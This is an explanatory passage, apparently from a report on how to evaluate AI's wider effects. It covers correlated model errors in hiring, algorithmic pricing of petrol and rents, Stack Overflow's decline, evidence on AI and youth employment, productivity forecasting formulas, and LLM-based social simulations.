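It is also unrealistic to assume independent errors in hiring without AI, because human recruiters share prejudices and habits. If three human recruiters with the same individual error rates would all have wrongly rejected the same 6% of applicants, their ratio is already 7.5. Adopting AI has then raised the share shut out by 2 percentage points, rather than the 7.2 points calculated by assuming independent errors.

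*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. It also examines the objection that monoculture affects how much control applicants have over their prospects. A shared algorithm could make it harder for applicants to work towards a better result, but it could also make the system too easy to game. The paper concludes that such considerations point in both directions.

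Sharing components doesn't always have the same effect. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. A supply-chain map can therefore suggest where errors may coincide, but an evaluator still has to run the systems on the same cases and compare their mistakes.

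### Correlated errors in hiring

Using models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

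In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models from different companies on simulated hiring. They used data on real careers and vacancies to generate a job advert and two applicants, then asked each model which applicant to call for interview. They changed one applicant's name and graduation date to signal eight combinations of race, gender and age. They repeated this across 76 occupations, with 121,600 requests per model.

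The researchers also compared each base model with its post-trained version, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and give better answers. The post-trained models were better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job, and they agreed with one another much more. The share of applicants the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

Some of this increase is harmless, because one of the two applicants had to lose each time, and ten good recruiters would also agree if one applicant was clearly better qualified. The differences between groups are more worrying. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Among post-trained models, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's race, gender and age.

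In an earlier experiment with real employers, cited by Bone and colleagues, discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly from firm to firm, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could try another. Trying another firm helps less if firms adopt models with the same bias. But the tested models were fairly small, and real employers may give a model different instructions or have a person review its choices. To measure exclusion in an actual labour market, an evaluator would need to follow the same applicants across many employers, which requires the employers' cooperation or applicants willing to share their results.

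### Petrol prices in Germany

Systems can also cause harm together when none of them makes a mistake. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to the authorities, so the researchers had detailed price records, but no list of which stations used the software.

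The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Software can change prices more often than a manager can, make smaller changes, and react faster to competitors. The researchers looked for lasting shifts in the frequency, size and speed of price changes, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted at about the same time. The classification is imperfect because some stations may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, such as a new manager.

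Adopters may also differ from other stations. A station might buy the software because it expects its local market to become more profitable. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand, because a head office's decision to promote the software nationally should have little to do with local demand.

On average, adoption raised margins by about 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Areas with exactly two stations were especially informative, because the researchers could compare what happened when neither, one or both adopted:

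| Stations using the software | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One of two | None detected |
| Both | Up 28% |

If the software raised profits by predicting demand better, stations should have gained from it even if they had no rival or their rival didn't use it. Weaker competition explains the results better. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that it gradually learned that undercutting a fast-reacting rival is unprofitable. Pricing programs have learned similar behaviour in simulated markets. This can happen without anyone agreeing to fix prices, but price records alone can't establish what the software had learned.

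If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in it adds about 2.2 cents a litre, or 90 cents for a 40-litre tank. Testing the software at a single station would not have predicted this cost to drivers. Even a trial that gave it to one randomly chosen station in each area would probably have found no effect. An evaluator would need to randomise whole areas, so that every station in some areas had the software.

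### RealPage and rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it confidential information about their rents and leases, and that its software used this information to help them avoid competing with one another. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar the software from using competitors' non-public data less than a year old when recommending rents. A monitor would check that RealPage complied. The settlement needed a judge's approval and included no financial penalty or admission of wrongdoing. It therefore left open how much the software had raised rents, which is what matters most to an evaluator.

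Calder-Wang and Kim (2023), in *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices*, examined whether pricing software helps landlords respond to demand or helps them keep rents high together, and found evidence of both. Buildings with the software raised rents faster in booms and cut them more in downturns than other buildings in the same market, as expected if it helps landlords respond to demand. However, where more landlords used such software, rents were higher for tenants of both adopters and non-adopters.

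The higher rents in buildings without the software are a spillover, so comparing buildings with and without it understates its effect. Comparing whole cities with different adoption rates is better, although landlords may adopt the software first in cities where rents are about to rise anyway.

### Fewer public answers on Stack Overflow

The harm can also fall on a shared resource, such as the answers on Stack Overflow. If 200 people each save ten minutes by reading an answer there, they save over 33 hours in total. A chatbot's answer may be just as good and arrive sooner, but it stays in a private conversation where other people can't read it.

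Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used a form of difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at when it came out. In the 2024 version of their study, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to the other sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Some Russian and Chinese users could still reach ChatGPT, so the true effect may have been larger.

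Other explanations are possible. Stack Overflow was losing activity before ChatGPT, and many users found it unfriendly to beginners, but a slow decline doesn't easily explain a sudden drop relative to similar sites. The site's volunteer moderators went on strike in June 2023, after the six months had ended. A ban on answers written by ChatGPT may have had some effect, and programmers in Russia and China may have had their own reasons for posting more or less that winter.

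In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found fewer visits and questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, but no similar decline in programmers' communities on Reddit. They suggest that people go to Reddit partly to interact with other people. If so, chatbots do more damage to sites that people visit only for answers.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of posts, as measured by users' votes, and a similar decline in posting among experienced and inexperienced users. This suggests that the site lost useful contributions as well as repetitive or poor questions. Readers can now ask a chatbot themselves, so they lose most when the chatbot doesn't know the answer, for example because the software is new.

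That could also become a problem for the chatbots, because developers train models on public answers written by people. In the supply chain graph, arrows run both ways between the website and the model. AI companies have begun to pay for some of this material. Cen and colleagues cite a September 2026 news report that estimated the value of OpenAI's agreement with Reddit at about $70 million. The money goes to the site's owner, so it doesn't directly encourage people to write more answers.

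A test of the chatbot's answers cannot detect any of this, and a chatbot that scores better could even speed the decline, because more people would stop asking questions in public. To find out whether shared knowledge is shrinking, an evaluator could regularly write questions about newly released software and check how many have a correct public answer within a month.

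## Detecting effects on employment and productivity across an economy

An evaluator could measure how pricing software affects drivers by comparing areas where every petrol station has it with areas where none does. Nobody can make the same kind of comparison to measure AI's effect on a whole economy, because AI has reached every sector and no similar economy has gone without it.

AI spread while other things that affect employment were changing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eight months after US interest rates began to rise, and many firms were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Changes in trade also move jobs between industries. If office employment falls, any of these could be the reason.

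Within one economy, economists compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. Some also compare age groups, because AI may do more of a beginner's work than an expert's.

### A triple difference

In an invented economy, employment changes as follows over three years:

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | −10% | −4% | −6 points |
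| Older workers | −2% | +1% | −3 points |

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by 6 points relative to other jobs. Older workers' employment in exposed jobs also fell, by 3 points on the same measure, perhaps because high interest rates hurt the firms that offer those jobs. Looking only at young workers could therefore overstate AI's effect. Subtracting the older workers' difference from the young workers' gives −6 − (−3) = −3 points. This is called a triple difference because it compares two periods, two kinds of job and two age groups.

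The −3 points are an effect of AI only if, without AI, the gap between exposed and other jobs would have changed by the same amount for young and older workers. This assumption can hold even if interest rates hurt exposed jobs at every age or young workers in every job, but it fails if they hurt young workers in exposed jobs in particular.

A general hiring freeze could violate this assumption. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, while a warehouse worker may have started at 18. If every employer stops hiring, the number of 22-year-olds in offices falls faster than the number in warehouses, and a researcher using the triple difference would wrongly attribute that gap to AI.

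The estimate also assumes that AI does not affect older workers, because −3 is the effect on young workers minus the effect on older ones. If AI cut older workers' employment in exposed jobs by 2 points, its effect on young workers was −5 points. If it raised older workers' employment by 2 points, its effect on young workers was −1 point.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The latest version, from August, covers firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

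The researchers divided occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In the data up to July 2025, this shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

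Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

The study found no widespread loss of jobs, but a large effect on young workers could be hard to detect in total employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in its payroll sample in November 2022. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point gap in growth and nobody found work elsewhere, total employment would be only about 0.9% lower (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21).

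### Other explanations for the gap

Critics have proposed several other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018:

| What the researchers adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
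|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates makes no difference here, partly because the jobs that rates affect most, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected offices. The timing is better evidence that interest rates don't explain the gap, because it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

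Over-hiring by technology companies cannot explain much of the gap either. The gap hardly changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. These results are also evidence against another possible explanation, a 2022 US tax change that made software development more expensive for firms.

Researchers disagree more about the effect of remote work, which may make firms reluctant to hire beginners who need supervision. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as ADP data allowed and still found a link with AI exposure. The teams also defined junior workers differently: Lambert and Schindler used role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

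Education is the most serious difficulty. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, so AI exposure is hard to separate from having a degree. If the pandemic left young graduates with weaker skills, firms may be hiring fewer of them for that reason, and −9 is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and −18 is better. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

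Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, and the payroll data show this too. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed, and by November 2022 it had returned to about where it was in 2018 and 2019. It then fell by about another 17 points. The end of a boom alone should not have pushed it below its earlier level.

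The pattern of AI use offers some further support, because young people's employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. It is not obvious why interest rates would cause that difference. Still, the jobs that are easiest to hand over to AI may also be the ones that firms were already moving abroad or automating with ordinary software.

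The gap is much smaller in a national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed jobs fell behind by 13 points in the ADP payroll data but by only 2 in the survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses account for part of this difference, but young people may also have found jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, in which case the payroll figures overstate the loss.

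The results also depend on the method. Earlier versions of the study led with an estimate comparing jobs within the same firm, so that a firm in trouble would not distort the result. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing the new version in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledge that improvements to the data made these estimates more sensitive to technical choices. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

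The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Something has made it harder for young people to enter exposed occupations at these firms, and AI fits the timing and the ages of the workers affected better than interest rates do. It is uncertain how much of the 19% is due to AI, and the education adjustment alone could halve that amount.

### No change in Danish pay and hours

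The payroll study does not identify which firms use AI, because the firms in ADP's data are anonymous. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses data from Denmark that include this information. The researchers worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and teaching. In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces described their use of chatbots and their employers' policies. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

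They then used difference-in-differences to compare people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not. The groups were on similar paths before the release, which supports the comparison, and a firm's age, size and productivity explained very little about whether it encouraged chatbot use.

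Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, with confidence intervals that exclude an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Even people who used chatbots every day, or reported large benefits, earned no more than they otherwise would have. Workplaces that encouraged AI did not hire fewer people or shed more, and the same was true for early-career workers.

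A 2% limit is fairly tight, but the study could still miss smaller effects. If chatbots saved people 3% of their time and a tenth of that benefit reached their pay, earnings would rise by 0.3%, which the study could not distinguish from zero.

The comparison between workplaces is also weaker than it looks, because many people use chatbots at work without their employer's encouragement. About 41% of workers had used one at work where the employer did nothing, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged it. If using a chatbot cut a person's hours by 5%, average hours in the two kinds of workplace would differ by only 5% × 0.35, or about 1.8%.

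The survey found changes that don't appear in pay records. Workers reported new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and teachers who had never used a chatbot spent time dealing with their pupils' use of them. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average. They may also have been ambitious people who would have changed occupation anyway.

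### How both studies could be right

The Danish study mostly covers people who already have jobs, whereas the American shortfall consists of young people whom firms did not hire. The Danish records also end in December 2024, so they would not show any growth in AI's effect on hiring in 2025 and 2026.

Humlum and Vestergaard also studied young workers, so these differences do not settle the matter. They found that early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but that firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving the decline.

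AI may affect employers that don't use it, which may explain why comparing firms can show no effect when comparing occupations does. Suppose accounting firms with chatbots hire 10% fewer trainees because the chatbots do some of the trainees' work. Accounting firms without chatbots also hire 10% fewer, because their small-business clients now ask ChatGPT for help. Comparing the two kinds of firm shows no effect, but comparing accountants with nurses shows the full 10%. Firms that don't use AI might also stop hiring because they expect to use it soon.

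Exposed occupations may also have declined in both countries because of weaker education or the end of the pandemic boom, rather than AI. The Danish results make it unlikely that firms replaced many beginners with chatbots they had already adopted, at least up to the end of 2024. To test the other explanations, researchers could extend the Danish records to 2026 and check whether young people's employment fell most at firms whose customers had started using AI.

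### The Federal Reserve's assessment

Economists at the US central bank (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and judged that AI's effects on the labour market had so far been small and somewhat mixed. They saw some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expected most of the change to come later.

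They also found only small effects on productivity growth across the economy. US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the increase mostly began before generative AI spread, so AI is unlikely to have started it. AI could still have helped keep it going, which is much harder to detect. If people did a fifth of all work with AI, and AI made that work 5% more productive, total productivity would rise by 1%, or about a third of a percentage point a year over three years. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

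Evaluators also need to separate the effects of building AI from the effects of using it. Data centres have pushed up investment and the price of memory chips, and Carollo and colleagues found that AI-related price rises were large enough to raise inflation. An economy can therefore grow because companies are building data centres, even if AI has not yet made anyone else more productive.

The economists completed most of this analysis in June 2026, and newer evidence on young people is less reassuring. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper from September, found that among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

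This finding can be consistent with the ADP data, in which base pay hardly changed. If a graduate takes a job in a café because no accounting firm is hiring, the graduate earns less even though the salary for each job stays the same. Data that follow graduates would show this loss, but data that follow jobs would not. As before, the finding should be read with caution because other things also changed for graduates in these years.

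### Counting jobs that don't exist

The largest recent estimate of lost jobs uses a projected trend instead of a comparison group. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the group RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at the 2005–19 rate. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on the projected trend.

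The second number is a counterfactual, and it depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. These are rough figures for what happens if the trend after 2019 would have been slightly different even without AI:

| Yearly growth compared with the 2005–19 trend | Expected jobs | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points faster | 34.1 million | 2.2 million |
| The same | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.3 points slower | 32.7 million | 0.8 million |
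| 0.7 points slower | 31.8 million | None |

A difference of 0.7 points a year could come from more people retiring or fewer people immigrating. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of the gap.

White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. This comparison is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on a projected trend, but it starts when many firms still had more staff than they needed.

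The method can be tested on years before chatbots existed. A trend fitted to 1990–2004 and extended to 2011 would probably also produce a large number of missing jobs, because of the financial crisis. If such projections are often wrong by a million jobs or more, a gap of 1.5 million is weak evidence about AI. The report's figures on job adverts are more useful because they compare industries that use AI widely with the economy as a whole. In the year to June 2026, the share of adverts that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in those industries, but hardly changed across the economy.

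### Why the results rarely concern a single system

All these studies assess AI as a whole. Exposure scores describe what language models in general can do, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reached the same occupations at about the same time. An analyst who finds that young accountants have lost jobs cannot tell which product was responsible.

We cannot work out how much of the effect each AI system caused from its market share. Suppose AI has cut young people's employment in exposed jobs by 3%, and one company's chatbot accounts for a third of all use. If that chatbot disappeared, most of its users would switch to a competitor, and employment might hardly change, so we cannot infer that the chatbot caused a fall of 1%.

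To isolate one AI system's effect on the economy, an evaluator needs an event that affects that system alone, such as a long outage or a ban in one country, and a count of how many people switched to something else. A trial inside a firm is usually more practical. Estimates of effects on the whole economy can matter a great deal to a government planning training or unemployment benefits, but they give a firm little help in choosing between two AI assistants.

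### Stanford's AI Economic Indicators

Studies of this kind go out of date quickly, so some researchers have begun to publish regular figures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI Economic Indicators on 10 June with three public dashboards:

- **The Canaries Dashboard** updates the main payroll results every month.
- **The Takeoff Tracker** follows productivity, investment and other signs that AI might be causing explosive economic growth.
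- **The Adoption Monitor** collects surveys of how many workers and firms use AI.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports on its home page that the Takeoff Tracker's 12 indicators show "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". In the Adoption Monitor, one survey shows a fall in the use of generative AI at work, while two others show a rise towards 50%. The lab also wants to measure changes in the skills that employers ask for, and benefits that ordinary statistics may miss, such as the value people get from a free chatbot.

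Monthly figures are easy to over-interpret. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reported that July employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall. Each figure covers twelve months and overlaps with the next, so the 34 falls are not separate pieces of evidence. Total employment in highly exposed jobs was 0.1% higher than a year earlier.

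Employment can also fall in the comparison group. In the lab's October update, employment of young women had fallen over the past year by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. That gap of 1.8 points is much smaller than the average of 5.8 points a year since November 2022. The least exposed group has only 6.4% of the sample's jobs, so the narrowing may be noise. If the gap stays that narrow, young women's job losses will look less like an effect of AI and more like a general shortage of entry-level jobs.

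## Forecasting effects with models and simulations

Payroll records cover only the past. A government deciding how many training places to fund in 2030 needs an estimate of how AI will have affected jobs by then, and it has to get that estimate from a forecasting model. Such a model is a set of explicit assumptions about how people, firms and machines behave, written as equations or a computer program.

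Evaluators also need such models before a company releases a system, when there are no users to observe. Some trials would be too harmful to conduct, such as starting a bank run to find out whether AI traders make it worse. A small trial can also mislead if an effect appears only at full scale. A navigation app may save time for its first hundred users but cause jams once the whole town follows its advice.

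### The task-based growth formula

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity come from a short formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It estimates the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

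The first term is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or help with. The second is the fraction of those tasks that firms can profitably hand to AI within the period. The third is the average saving on labour costs in those tasks. The fourth is labour's share of the value produced, because saving on wages does not reduce the cost of buildings or machines.

The formula relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which allows economists to add up small savings. If AI makes tasks worth 5% of GDP 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5% more. With Acemoglu's inputs, the gain over ten years is:

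0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got about ten times as much. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool updated in November 2026, lists both sets of inputs. The last column here shows how Acemoglu's result changes if he adopts only that one input from Aghion and Bunel:

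| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **About 10** | |

The share of exposed tasks matters most, and labour's share hardly matters. No single disagreement is larger than threefold, but the differences multiply.

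*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, traces Acemoglu's two most important inputs to their sources. The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, which describe the language models of early 2023. The 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which is an odd basis for estimating what chatbots and agents can profitably do. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) put the exposed share at 40%, which would double Acemoglu's result if nothing else changed.

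The Stone Center also includes three scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), who define the inputs slightly differently. Their modest scenario has inputs close to Acemoglu's and gives a 0.7% gain, but in six years instead of ten. Their extreme scenario gives a 13.4% gain by 2030, assuming that AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60% of cases and costs in those cases fall by about 55%.

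Researchers cannot yet use national statistics to resolve the vague disagreement about AI's importance, but the formula still helps by breaking the disagreement into four numbers that they can check separately.

### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important ways AI could raise growth, such as speeding up research. Suppose productivity would grow by 1% a year without AI, entirely because of research, and AI makes research 20% faster. If growth speeds up in proportion, productivity after ten years will be about 2% higher than it would have been without AI, which is three times Acemoglu's entire estimate.

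The formula also omits new and expanded tasks. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) points out that when some of a job's tasks disappear, the remaining ones may expand and new ones may emerge. A translator who no longer drafts routine documents might spend more time advising clients, and the formula has no term for the value of that advice.

The formula also treats the cost saving as fixed. Jones and Tonetti argue that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If the machine's cost falls by 5% a year relative to the worker's, the machine is about 40% cheaper than the worker after ten years.

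These omissions suggest that 0.66% is too low. But Acemoglu says it could be too high, because early trials of AI mostly studied tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on harder ones.

### Why gains may come in jumps

Multiplying averages also leaves out how tasks fit together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step alone or with AI's help, or AI can do a chain of consecutive steps. Firms then group steps into jobs, weighing the benefits of specialisation against the cost of coordinating people.

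Suppose a report takes a person four steps of 30 minutes each. AI can do a step almost instantly, but each time the work passes from AI back to a person, somebody spends 25 minutes checking it. If AI is good enough only for the first and third steps, the firm needs two checks and saves 10 minutes in total. If AI becomes good enough for the second step too, it can do the first three without a handoff. If one check is still enough for all three, the firm saves 65 minutes. Automating the second step thus saves a further 55 minutes, the 30 a person spent on it plus the 25 spent on the extra check. The firm might even give AI a step that a person does better, to avoid another check.

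This means a firm must cross two thresholds. AI must first be competent at single tasks, and the firm must then organise work so that AI's output needs few hand-offs. A forecaster who extrapolates from today's savings on single tasks could be too optimistic about the next two years and too pessimistic about the next ten. Demirer and colleagues' model is theoretical, so it shows that gains can jump in this way but not how many firms are close to a jump.

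### Agent-based models

An agent-based model is a computer program that represents each person or firm as an "agent", which follows its own rules and reacts to the other agents. The modeller runs the program and observes what happens to the group.

In a hypothetical town, 100 commuters each drive to work on one of two roads. Each road takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for every car on it. At first 60 people take the first road and 40 take the second, and the average journey lasts 20.4 minutes. Then an app starts sending its users down whichever road was faster the day before. The other drivers stick to their usual road.

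| Drivers with the app | Users' average journey | Other drivers' average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.2 minutes | 20.2 minutes |
| 50 | 25 minutes | 20.2 minutes |
| 100 | 30 minutes | – |

With 100 users, everybody crowds onto the second road one day and the first road the next, and every journey takes 30 minutes, even though each driver's rule is sensible for one person. A trial with 10 users would not have revealed this problem, because the app saves a minute when so few people use it. The developer can also use the model to test a remedy before release. If the app sends half its users down each road, every journey takes 20 minutes.

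An agent-based model can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that they produced it in real life. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, give the example of Thomas Schelling's models from the early 1970s, in which segregated neighbourhoods emerge from individuals' preferences about their neighbours. Critics pointed out that the models leave out structural racism and discriminatory lending, which also segregated real cities.

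### A market of AI agents

Researchers can now replace hand-written rules with language models, which read a description of a situation and decide what to do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. In the larger version, 100 assistants each shopped for a customer who wanted, for example, a certain Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, and 300 other agents represented restaurants. The assistants could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

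The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price. An order was worth twice its average price if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If a dish costs $10 on average, an assistant that buys it for $9 at a suitable restaurant gains the customer $11. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the same purchase loses the customer $9.

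When the search showed assistants the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Assistants also took the first of three offers they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely took the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from better food or lower prices.

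The simulation uses language models to represent language models, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that they behave like people. However, the customers and restaurants were invented, and the models are more than a year old. The agents also couldn't learn from experience, so the simulation doesn't show whether restaurants would start competing on speed.

### Simulated people on social media

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used language models in place of people, which requires a bolder assumption. The researchers created 500 simulated users with profiles based on a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, GPT-4o-mini determined whether a user would post, repost or follow somebody. They ran the simulation five times.

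The users sorted themselves into political camps, and about 92% of ties were within the same camp. This corresponds to an average of −0.84 on an index that runs from −1, when people follow only their own side, to +1, when they follow only the other side. The most popular 10% of users had at least three-quarters of all followers.

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six reforms, and none solved these problems. Showing strangers' posts chronologically instead of by popularity cut the top user's follower count from 203 to 56 on average, but it did not reduce the political divide, and it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. Promoting empathetic and well-reasoned posts raised the share of ties across camps from about 8% to 13%, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

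The researchers conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. The evidence is stronger for the political divide than for unequal attention. In the basic version, a simple recommendation algorithm filled half of each user's feed with popular posts from strangers. Without it, the divide persisted, but attention became much more equal.

### Plausible behaviour is not validation

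These simulated users behaved much as people do online, but that does not make them a reliable guide to what a reform would do. Larooij and Törnberg had made this objection themselves in their review of 35 earlier simulations. In 22 of them, the main evidence of validity was subjective, such as whether people or another language model found the agents believable.

The review instead recommends "operational validity", meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. To test a change to a news feed, researchers need simulated users who react to posts as real users would, but it hardly matters whether the simulated users' own posts sound human. Language models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about echo chambers, so the simulated users may be reproducing what that writing describes. By the standard of operational validity, *Can We Fix Social Media?*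 is only a first step. The researchers repeated the simulation with two other language models, but checked the results mainly against well-known patterns, a comparison that their review counts as subjective evidence.

Defenders of the method accept much of this. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) replies that theoretical arguments have limits and that only rigorous testing can show whether the simulations work.

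*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in a field experiment who got more news recommendations on YouTube. The researchers showed the simulated users a feed of 40 posts, with two or four replaced by news. For each extra percentage point of news in the feed, news rose as a share of the simulated users' activity by 1.33 points when two posts were replaced and 1.11 points when four were. For real people, it rose by 1.36 points.

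The match is encouraging but loose, because the people watched videos, whereas the agents liked, shared and commented on posts. No human experiment supports the study's most striking result, which is that moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced over four times as much engagement with news as adding four posts in random places. Real users also favour the top of a feed, but a language model reads the whole feed as one long text and may give too much weight to the beginning. In the unaltered feed, 70% of the agents' activity went to the first three posts.

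### How to check a model

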